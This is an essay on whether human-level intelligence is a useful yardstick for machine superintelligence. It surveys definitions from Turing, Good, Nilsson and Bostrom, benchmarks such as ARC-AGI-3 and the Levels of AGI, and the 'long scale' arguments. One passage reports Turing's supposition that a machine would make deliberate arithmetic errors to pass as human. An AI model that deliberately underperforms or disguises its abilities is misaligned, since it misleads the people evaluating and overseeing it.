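# Is human-level intelligence a meaningful benchmark for machine superintelligence?

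## What "human-level" and "superintelligence" mean

A superintelligence is a machine that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. A human-level AI is a machine that matches human performance on some stated set of tasks. Both terms compare machines with people, and for a long time it hardly mattered which people or which tasks a writer had in mind, because machines were so far behind at nearly everything.

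Programs passed the best human players at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, but in late 2026 they still fail at much ordinary professional work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much coding agents (AI programs that carry out long software tasks independently) speed up the company's own research, and found their performance uneven. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing code for inference (running a finished model).

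Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the same unevenness within single tasks. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 for a business and got a plan that would have been impressive from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. Asked to rebuild a famously punishing literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the model did work that Mollick thinks would have taken people months. But its first version was accurate and joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model noticed none of the faults itself, though it fixed each one in minutes once Mollick pointed it out. Mollick defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and judged that the model "almost" qualified. The terms "human-level" and "superintelligence"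 do not make clear whether such a machine is above or below human level, partly because the people who shaped them had different comparisons in mind.

### Four definitions and their yardsticks

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. He later restated the game with a man in the woman's place, so that the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The test therefore compares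 a machine's conversation with an ordinary person's, and another ordinary person is the judge.

The imitation game does not reward a machine for being better than a person. Turing saw that "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic would give a machine away, and supposed that it would make deliberate mistakes. In one of his paper's sample exchanges, the witness pauses for thirty seconds and then gets an addition wrong by a hundred. Passing is therefore evidence of human-level conversation, but not of anything higher. How much it shows about other abilities has been disputed ever since. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) lists the standing complaints that the test is too behavioural and too dependent on language, alongside the philosopher Daniel Dennett's defence of conversation as a proxy for many other abilities. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed in 2025, the news drew little attention, according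 to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, compared machines with the cleverest person rather than the ordinary one. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*). Good used this definition to argue that, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

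That argument depends on only one of the "intellectual activities", designing machines. A machine that was exceptionally good at this but had no feel for poetry would set off the same explosion. Good also compared the machine with any one man, but teams and companies design computers, so a machine that outperformed each engineer individually might still fall short of the firm that employs them. Perhaps Good meant the word "far" to cover this.

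Later writers have adjusted the definition. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) applies it to an "intelligent machine" but requires only that the machine be on a par with people, which makes it a definition of human-level intelligence. *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) changes it to allow for tasks like noughts and crosses, where perfect play is so easy that nobody can far surpass a competent adult. It requires a superintelligence to be either better than all humans by a significant margin or optimal, meaning that no better performance is possible.

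Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, suggested replacing Turing's test with an "employment test" in a 2005 proposal reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*. A program passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress towards human level. Nilsson took the jobs from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500. The sample he showed to students in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008) ranges from dishwasher and roofer's helper to geographer and marriage counsellor. He later relaxed the test so that machines need only be capable of the work, whether or not employers use them for it, because many present jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did.

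Nilsson's reply to colleagues who might call the test far too hard was "After all, humans do all of those things." No single human does all of them, though. In *What is AGI?*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI risk, adopted the employment test as its working definition but doubted that any one person could pass the vocational exams for a long list of occupations. The test requires only acceptable work, but across an enormous range of jobs. A machine that passed would have a breadth that no individual has ever had, and Nilsson would still call it human-level. OpenAI's charter uses a closely related test when it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

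The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word "superintelligence". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) and *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009) both compare the machine with the best human brains, and in the second it "vastly outperforms" them in every significant cognitive domain. His 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, has a looser definition: an intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest. The notes of an online *Superintelligence Reading Group* quote this definition and describe it as vague. It no longer mentions the best humans, so it leaves unclear whether a superintelligence must greatly exceed a typical adult or the best specialist in every field, which would be a very different feat.

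The book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and the standard of comparison changes again with each. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, describes the first as a system that does what a typical human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence* compares it with "any current cognitive system", a phrase broad enough to include companies and whole scientific fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's notes on this chapter, describes it as a system that can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

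Those notes also show that some of the three forms are easier to measure than others. Suppose the task is to find a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching side by side do only a little better than one. Nobody has a ready way to say what ten times the quality would mean. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually bring about the others, so all three have the same "indirect reach" even though they start out good at different things. If he is right, the distinction matters less for the eventual outcome than for what anyone could observe along the way.

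A machine that thought exactly like an average office worker, but a million times faster, would meet some of these definitions and not others. It would pass Turing's test if it slowed its replies down, and it would be a speed superintelligence by definition. It would fail Nilsson's test because it has no hands and couldn't wash dishes. Whether it would meet Good's definition depends on whether an average mind with a thousand lifetimes to spend on a problem can get as far as a brilliant one gets in an afternoon, which none of the definitions settles.

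### Three questions that the debate runs together

People who argue about human level are often answering different questions.

One question is whether human level is a useful milestone, in that something of practical importance changes when a machine reaches it. The answer matters to employers and lawyers. Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in October 2025 so that some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI, with an expert panel to verify any claim that it has. Scientific American asks how the panel is supposed to decide. An earlier version of the deal reportedly avoided this difficulty by defining AGI by profits of more than $100 billion, without any comparison to humans.

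Another question is whether human level is a natural point on a scale of intelligence, where something about thinking itself changes. Human level can be a useful benchmark even if it isn't, just as the height of a doorway matters to someone moving a wardrobe even though nothing special happens to length at that height. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires only that the machine be better at design than its designers were. If less intelligent creatures had built the first computers, the threshold would have been lower and the argument would work just as well.

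Chess is a reason to doubt that passing human level is evidence of superintelligence, or of anything close to it. Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor", and in 1976 Good still thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace of" ultraintelligence. When MIRI collected both remarks in 2013, machines had surpassed the best players some fifteen years earlier, but general machine intelligence still appeared to be decades away.

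The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" each time a machine meets the definition, so that it still sets humans apart. No doubt there is some vanity in this, but in the case of chess the change was correct. The program that beat Garry Kasparov could only play chess, which showed that playing chess well doesn't require the general ability people had thought it did. Each new success raises the same question of whether the test was easier than it looked or the machine has acquired an ability that will carry over to other tasks.

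### Position in a crowd and height of a bar

Part of the confusion comes from the kind of scale people have in mind. A norm-referenced scale scores people by their position in a population. On a children's growth chart, for example, a girl at the 90th percentile for height is taller than 90% of girls her age, and her percentile would fall if the others all grew five centimetres and she did not. IQ works the same way. A criterion-referenced scale scores people by the difficulty of what they did, regardless of how many others can do it, as when a high jump is measured by the height of the bar.

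Good's definition and Bostrom's are norm-referenced, meaning that they judge a machine by comparing it with people. If the thousand cleverest people alive died, a machine that had just missed Good's threshold might meet it without any change in its workings. Nilsson's test is closer to a fixed standard because each job has some level of acceptable work, although the list of jobs still comes from a human economy.

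Norm-referenced scales also have a ceiling. Once a machine outscores everyone in the sample, its percentile stops rising, and the scale has no unit for "greatly exceeds." These scales are also biased toward the population that sets the norm. When every ability is scored against the human average, humans as a group have an even profile by construction, while any other kind of mind looks uneven.

Most existing mental tests carry assumptions of this kind. Phillip Ackerman, a psychologist writing for the OECD, traces them to the work of Charles Spearman and of Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon in the 1900s. Ability tests since then have mostly been designed to explain and predict differences between people, so they are poorly suited to judging whether a machine can replace a person. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist also writing for the OECD, agrees that some human tests do judge fitness for a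 task, but points out that even these assume every test-taker has the basic features of human intelligence. An employer can learn something about applicants' schooling and care by asking them to do a sum in their heads, but would learn nothing similar from giving the same sum to a pocket calculator.

### Human-like and human-level

Davis's point depends on a distinction that Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) draw in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*. Human-like intelligence works by processes comparable to ours, while human-level intelligence achieves comparable results, and neither implies the other. A faithful simulation of a toddler's mind would be human-like but well below adult level. In 1958, Newell and colleagues imagined the opposite case, a chess device that would differ from human thought as a wheel differs from a leg, using quite different methods but being supremely effective.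 Turing's game doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it requires answers that look human, including mistakes, but doesn't restrict how the machine produces them. Turing granted that a machine might do something worth calling thinking that was very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it wouldn't apply to a machine that passed.

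People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so an examiner can infer much about a person's other abilities from a few tests. That inference is based on experience with human minds. If a machine reaches the same score in a different way, an examiner cannot tell from the score alone whether it also has the abilities that usually accompany that score in people.

These disagreements lead to four positions on the human benchmark. Its defenders hold that people understand human performance better than any other reference point, and that machines' effect on the world depends largely on what they can do relative to people. Others accept a single long scale of intelligence but think the human position on it is an accident of evolution, and that machines may pass it without slowing down. Critics of a single scale argue that abilities do not fall into one order, so "smarter than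 a human" has no general meaning. Others argue that nobody can justify a claim of superintelligence without first having a theory of natural intelligence and its limits.

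## The case for measuring machines against people

Defenders of the human benchmark argue that people are the only known example of a mind that can learn law, cookery and algebra, so any account of broad intelligence has to start with them. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) took the list of necessary abilities in *A Definition of AGI* from human psychology for this reason. ARC Prize, the foundation behind a series of machine reasoning tests, calls people "our only proof point of general intelligence" in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

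Humans are a single example of broad intelligence. They show that the human set of abilities is enough for it, but not which of those abilities a machine could do without.

### Every test needs a scope

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC tests, starts his argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) from the No Free Lunch theorem. Under this theorem, any two problem-solving methods do equally well when their results are averaged over every possible problem. A method can beat chance only on problems that suit it, so "more intelligent" has no meaning until someone chooses a range of problems.

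Chollet grants that the theorem counts all possible problems equally, and that our universe presents a much narrower set, within which human intelligence might still be universal. He replies by comparing intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim and jump well too, so a large enough set of athletic tests would yield a general factor of fitness, but that wouldn't mean a very fit person could cope on the surface of Venus. Human thought has similar boundaries. People are close to optimal at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when psychologists asked for the longest route, people did worse than a crude rule of always going to the farthest point. Evolution prepared people for tasks like the first, which resembles finding one's way home, but not for tasks like the second.

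He concludes that tests should cover human tasks because they are "the only scope that we can meaningfully approach and assess". His conclusion conflicts with Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) summarizes as an agent's average performance over all computable tasks.

The argument is convincing as a reason to test machines on tasks that people care about, but weaker as a reason to score them against people. A tester could choose those tasks and still grade machines against fixed criteria rather than against human scores.

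Chollet's own measure of intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how well a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills over a stated range of tasks. The measure allows for how far those tasks differ from anything the system has met. If two players start with the same knowledge and each spend an hour on an unfamiliar game, the one who plays better at the end is more intelligent by this measure. Skill alone doesn't show intelligence, because a developer can produce it with hand-written knowledge or unlimited practice. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat the top human players, but within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

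This definition uses human ability as a reference point without treating it as a limit. Chollet sees no reason to assume that people learn as efficiently as possible, and says that a machine could surpass them either by learning the same tasks more efficiently or by covering a wider range of tasks. This gives "more intelligent than a person" two fairly definite meanings, making it more specific than most definitions of superintelligence.

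### Why crossing human level matters

Employers, teachers and security engineers plan around what people can do, so comparing machines with people is useful to them whichever theory of intelligence is right. A company deciding whether to hire an accountant or buy a program needs to know which does the accounts better, and doesn't need to place either on an absolute scale. If a bank's checks against forged documents assume that each forgery takes a skilled person several hours, they will fail once a machine can produce forgeries in seconds.

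The case for measuring machines against people supports tracking many comparisons rather than expecting a single threshold. A take-home essay stops being a useful exam when machines write as well as an ordinary student. Code review may keep working until machines can hide faults from the firm's best reviewer, and the two events could be years apart.

Defenders also point out that people understand the comparison. A legislator can understand what it means for a machine to solve unfamiliar puzzles in fewer moves than most people, but would get little from its average score over all computable tasks. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that without agreed measurements, researchers struggle to communicate progress and policymakers struggle to write good rules. But the comparison is often less clear than it sounds. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*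 (Aguilera Briones, 2026) notes that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort.

### Percentiles and profiles

Two frameworks are meant to fill in those details. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one, the "Levels of AGI", in 2023. It ranks systems by how they compare with people and separately labels them as narrow or general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Levels 2, 3 and 4 require a system to reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and Level 5, "Superhuman", requires it to outperform all humans.

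The version of the table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) places the Go program AlphaGo at Level 4 among narrow systems, and puts the chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at Level 5. A general system at Level 5 would be an artificial superintelligence, and the table lists none. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that the general systems of about 2024 reached only the first level of this scheme, "Emerging AGI". They also object that generality is a matter of degree, and propose five grades of breadth to replace the labels "narrow" and "general".

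Level 5 has the same ceiling as any norm-referenced scale. A general machine that slightly outperformed every human would get the same rating as one that could do a century of science in a week, and both would count as superintelligent. *From AGI to ASI* sets a stricter standard, reserving "superintelligence" for systems that far surpass median human ability across virtually all domains, but it doesn't specify how far.

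A system's level can also mislead about how fast it is improving. To reach a level, a general system has to meet the standard on most tasks, so its weaker abilities can keep its level low. It could outperform everyone alive at a third of all tasks and still be at a low level. If its developers fixed a few common weaknesses, it might rise several levels in a month without any sudden change in its strongest abilities. *From AGI to ASI* predicts something like this, because current models are already superhuman in many respects and the first machine with median human ability overall will be superhuman at many tasks.

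Hendrycks and colleagues keep the weaknesses in view by scoring a profile. They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and take their abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results by finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. Each of ten broad abilities is worth ten points, and 100 points means AGI. They published scores for two OpenAI models:

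| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

OpenAI has released several generations of models since, so these totals are out of date. The profile of scores is more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a profile no well-educated adult has.

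The equal weights are a choice. The scale also has as low a ceiling as the percentile scale. A machine that had memorized every book in every library would earn the same ten points for general knowledge as a well-read adult. A total of 100 would show that a machine has no large gap relative to such an adult, but not whether it is a superintelligence.

Both frameworks also need good data on people. In 2026, three years after the Levels of AGI, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* found that existing tests still missed parts of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with human performance.

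### The claim that human-level AI has arrived

In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that large language models had already reached human level. Their paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), assumes that individual people have general intelligence and requires of a machine only what we require of a person. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes how this removes many common objections. No individual knows everything, so a general intelligence needn't either. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, so a general intelligence doesn't need a working body. People have false memories and are still intelligent, so hallucinations don't disqualify a model.

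That leaves competence across many domains, and the four sort the evidence for it into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The next includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and they judged that leading models had reached it. The highest, which they call superhuman, requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. A few people have made such discoveries, so even this tier falls short of superintelligence.

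A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) objected that performance is not enough for intelligence, since a large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every question, could in principle handle any task. This is a good reason not to define intelligence as performance, but a weak reason to reject performance as evidence of intelligence. A table covering every possible hundred-word question would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no real system can succeed that way. Chollet's definition also excludes the table, because it never learns anything.

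In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that the mechanism by which language models generate text already explains their behaviour, so there is no need to infer understanding or intelligence. To establish general intelligence, he would want evidence of behaviour that the mechanism can't fully explain. This seems too strict, because people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained every human sentence in terms of neurons. The objection also requires a fuller understanding of the mechanism than researchers have. Bergen, one of the four, says they lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

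In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that language alone is not enough, citing Steve Wozniak's test of whether a machine could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. They also argue that human intelligence is not general, which would undermine the comparison entirely.

Aguilera Briones tested the similar claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under a definition based on performance, not under those based on levels of ability, psychometric profiles or skill-acquisition efficiency. The claim could not be judged under economic definitions without data on machines replacing workers.

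Those verdicts will soon be out of date, but they suggest that the human benchmark is least reliable for a machine that is far above people in some ways and below them in others, because that is where definitions conflict most. The definitions would all give the same result for a machine that greatly exceeded the best people at everything, so "superintelligence" may be easier to apply than "human-level" if the machine is far enough ahead.

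### A contract that depended on AGI

For about six months, Microsoft and OpenAI's October 2025 agreement in principle let an expert panel decide for both companies whether AGI had been achieved. Under the terms described in Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 either way.

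The arrangement appears to be over. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor a panel. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, reads this as the end of the clause.

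The companies dropped a comparison with human beings in favor of dates and a sum of money, which are easy to verify. They had more reason than almost anyone to care when machines reached human level, but a threshold is a poor basis for a contract if the parties can't tell when a machine has crossed it. Less than five months later, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra and, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, declared the AGI era based on one test score. That test, ARC-AGI-3, is among the most careful attempts so far to apply the human benchmark.

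### ARC-AGI-3

The test consists of small, unfamiliar computer games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the design, describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, with a handful of keys and no instructions. The player has to discover what the keys and objects do and what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols so that they depend as little as possible on what a player has already learned.

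Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them finished. So when the test launched in March 2026, some people could solve each game, but not necessarily everyone. The best of the leading models at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent.

Scores depend on the number of moves a machine needs on first meeting a game, which is a version of Chollet's efficiency with experience counted in moves. For each level of a game, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by moves and takes the player in the middle, or just above it, as the human baseline. If that person needed $h$ moves and the machine needs $a$, the machine's score for the level is

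$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A machine that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and the score for a game cannot exceed 100 per cent. The cap of 1.15 lets a machine offset a slightly inefficient level with a slightly better one, but prevents a lucky shortcut from dominating the result.

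Progress was fast. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Opus 5 at 30 per cent in July, GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent in September and GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent in November. The last two scores come from an adapted setup, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that the model can continue to use them. On the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent.

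A human baseline doesn't determine what a machine should be allowed to remember, so it isn't obvious which setup is the fair comparison. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that a future AGI should be able to succeed on the standard setup, which treats every company's model alike. But the adapted setup is arguably closer to what people did, because human players don't have to rebuild their train of thought from notes after each move. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the adapted setup, compared with 62.7 per cent on the standard one at maximum effort.

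Beating the baseline is still an important result. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It could test that prediction because it had a clear comparison with people, and it found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

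The result is weaker evidence of general intelligence because the games are closed and predictable. ARC Prize acknowledges this and says it is not claiming that the model is AGI. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agrees and expects the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended, real-world tasks. The score also counts only moves within the game, whereas Chollet's definition takes into account all of a system's earlier experience. *ARC-AGI-3* says the benchmark's makers believe that companies' models had absorbed so many similar puzzles that the two earlier ARC tests no longer measured adaptation properly. They made the private games unlike the public ones to prevent this, but a final score can't show how well that worked.

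A more basic limit of ARC-AGI-3 as a test of superintelligence is that its baseline is a middling player among those who finished a level, not the best person alive. In *momom2's shortform*, LessWrong user momom2 complains that the scoring prevents any measurement of superhuman performance. The formula supports this, since a machine that needs a tenth of the human number of moves gets the same credit as one that needs half. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score also ignores internal computation, so a model that deliberated for a week before each move would score the same as one that answered at once.

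Removing the cap would help only a little, because every level has a minimum number of moves needed to finish it, which the foundation estimates for players who already know the rules. If a person takes ten moves and the minimum is eight, no machine can finish in more than 20 per cent fewer moves than the person, however intelligent it is.

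## The view that human level is one arbitrary point on a long scale

The games in ARC-AGI-3 limit how far any machine can outdo a person. People who regard human level as an arbitrary point think most intellectual work has no such limit. In their view, humans happen to be the cleverest animals evolution has produced so far, but the scale of intelligence continues far above them. Nothing would slow a machine down at human level.

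### Yudkowsky's two diagrams

The best-known statement of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, which describes two diagrams. The first shows intelligence as people encounter it in daily life, where everyone they meet falls on a line between the "village idiot" at the left end and Einstein at the right. In the second, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, with the village idiot right next to Einstein, and the line continues to the right past Einstein.

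Yudkowsky measured distances on the scale of intelligence by how much brains differ in design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and the genetic differences between them may be minor adjustments. A chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either of theirs. Yudkowsky also thought the human brain was badly suited to science because it evolved for hunting deer and arguing over the meat.

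When Douglas Hofstadter saw the second diagram at a conference in 2006, he said that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky had reserved that end of the line for things like a brain the size of Jupiter. He admitted that such examples came from science fiction, which isn't evidence. Neither man had a measurement that could settle where Einstein belonged.

Other writers used this picture to forecast how quickly AI would pass human level, although differences in brain design don't translate directly into dates. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), explained that if AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. In a 2015 talk quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are*, Bostrom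 similarly imagined that machines would take many years of hard work to reach the level of a chimpanzee and then a village idiot, but would pass the physicist Ed Witten moments later.

The second diagram therefore supports both the claim that there is a great deal of room above the cleverest people and the claim that machines will pass through the human range quickly. Either could be true without the other. For example, machines could take a long time to cross the human range and still have much room to improve beyond it.

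### The argument in steps

Human ability is not a ceiling if the brain's limits come from the way people happened to evolve and could have been different.

1. Evolution and the needs of the body fixed the human brain's size, speed, memory and energy supply. No law about thinking did.
2. Engineers can build machines that are free of some of these limits.
3. A mind free of them could plan, learn, reason and remember better than any person.
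4. Human ability is therefore not a ceiling.

The forecast of a quick passage also needs a common scale, on which minds of every kind have a place.

5. Mice, chimpanzees, people and machines all fall on one scale of intelligence, and distances along it are meaningful.
6. On that scale, people stand close together compared with the distance between people and chimpanzees.
7. Progress in AI moves machines along the scale without slowing down near the human range.
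8. Machines will therefore go from the level of the dullest person to beyond the cleverest in a short time.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues for the first four steps. He lists the brain's constraints as cell count, energy, signal speed and frequency, memory, the reliability of its parts, and the rate at which information gets in and out. For example, the brain has to fit inside a skull, whereas a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. He concludes that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit".

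Shane Legg reaches the same conclusion in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). He says human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit. A data centre can exceed a brain at least a millionfold in size, power and signal speed, and Legg expects machines to outdo people at reasoning just as cranes outdo them at lifting.

Such comparisons show that a machine can have more of the resources that are limited in brains. Whether it would think better depends on which of those limits hold back human thought. A faster pen, for example, wouldn't help a novelist write better novels. Legg acknowledges this, and wonders whether some problems require so much computation that even a superintelligence would not be much better at them than people. He also says that every definition of superintelligence he has tried to write had significant problems.

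The first four steps don't require adding different abilities together. Carlsmith grants that intelligence has many dimensions, but so does the quality of a house, and a mansion can still be better than a shack. If a machine plans, learns, reasons and remembers better than any person, it is more intelligent however much each ability counts. The comparison becomes harder if the machine is better at some of these and worse at others.

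*Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues, 2021) says that people are highly intelligent relative to other animals but may be very limited on an absolute scale running from zero to what is physically possible. This distinction can help explain how human level can be both high and arbitrary. Evolution has been refining the brain's control of the body and senses for most of its history, but abstract reasoning is probably less than 100,000 years old. This is why mental arithmetic takes full attention, while tying a shoelace feels easy even though the brain handles many millions of signals to do it.

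This view requires an absolute scale of intelligence, but nobody knows how to place a mind on one. Korteling and colleagues illustrate their scale with computing capacity, which engineers can measure, but a computer with enormous capacity can still run an unintelligent program.

The claim that people are close together on the scale is harder to defend, because it requires comparable distances as well as an order. Alexander tried one possible measure, the encephalization quotient, which relates an animal's brain size to its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee when measured as a difference (5 versus 2), but smaller when measured as a ratio (3 versus 5).

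Brain volume gives yet another result. In a sample of 46 men, volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have between 275 and 500. The range among the men is nearly as large as the gap between the smallest of their brains and the largest chimpanzee brain. Alexander treats these figures as very weak proxies for intelligence, but they still show that "Einstein and the village idiot are close together" could be true on one measure and false on another.

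### Whether language explains the gap between people and apes

The usual evidence for a long scale is the difference between humans and apes. People build computers and send things into space, and apes do neither, so intelligence must be able to vary enormously. It would be a surprising coincidence if humans were at the top of the range. The online essay *How Smart Are Humans?* objects that people could achieve far more than apes without being far more intelligent.

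Language may explain most of the difference. It lets people exchange complex ideas and build on what earlier generations learned. In the essay's hypothetical case, only humans have an innate capacity for complex language, as the linguist Noam Chomsky thinks, and they are otherwise about one and a half times as intelligent as other primates. Those two differences might be enough to account for everything people have done. The writer adds in the discussion below the essay that orangutans with language might eventually outcompete humans without it.

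If this is right, the gap between people and apes comes mostly from a single step, acquiring complex language. A species either has complex language or lacks it, so it can't take that step again for another gain of the same size. Machines might still become considerably more intelligent than people, though the essay predicts "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

The objection also undermines the second diagram. If people are only one and a half times as intelligent as apes, the village idiot may be as far from Einstein as from a chimpanzee, and Hofstadter was right to want Einstein moved.

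Other writers agree that culture is important. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, attribute human achievement to the enormous communities of knowledge that language, and especially writing, made possible. Carlsmith accepts that one person without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He also observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater power.

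Evidence about people without language is poor. *How Smart Are Humans?* discusses Genie, a girl who spent her first 13 years in isolation and never acquired a first language. Some researchers estimated that at 14 she had a mental age between five and eight. But she had also suffered severe abuse, which could have harmed her development in other ways.

It may not be possible to separate language from the rest of intelligence. One commenter on the essay asks whether a monkey that could communicate perfectly, but was otherwise unchanged, could learn calculus. Teachers can train people to do many things that nobody has trained an ape to do, which suggests that people and apes differ in more than their cultures. The writer replies that nobody can get an ape to study mathematics, so its failure to learn doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. That is fair, but it makes the hypothesis very hard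 to test.

The objection also holds that the brain's methods may leave little room for improvement. Some problems need a minimum amount of computation, however clever the method. Nobody knows how close the brain's ways of learning and planning are to that minimum. If they are already close, machines could improve on people by having more speed, memory and data, but not by finding much better ways to think.

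### Copying minds, and being only just clever enough

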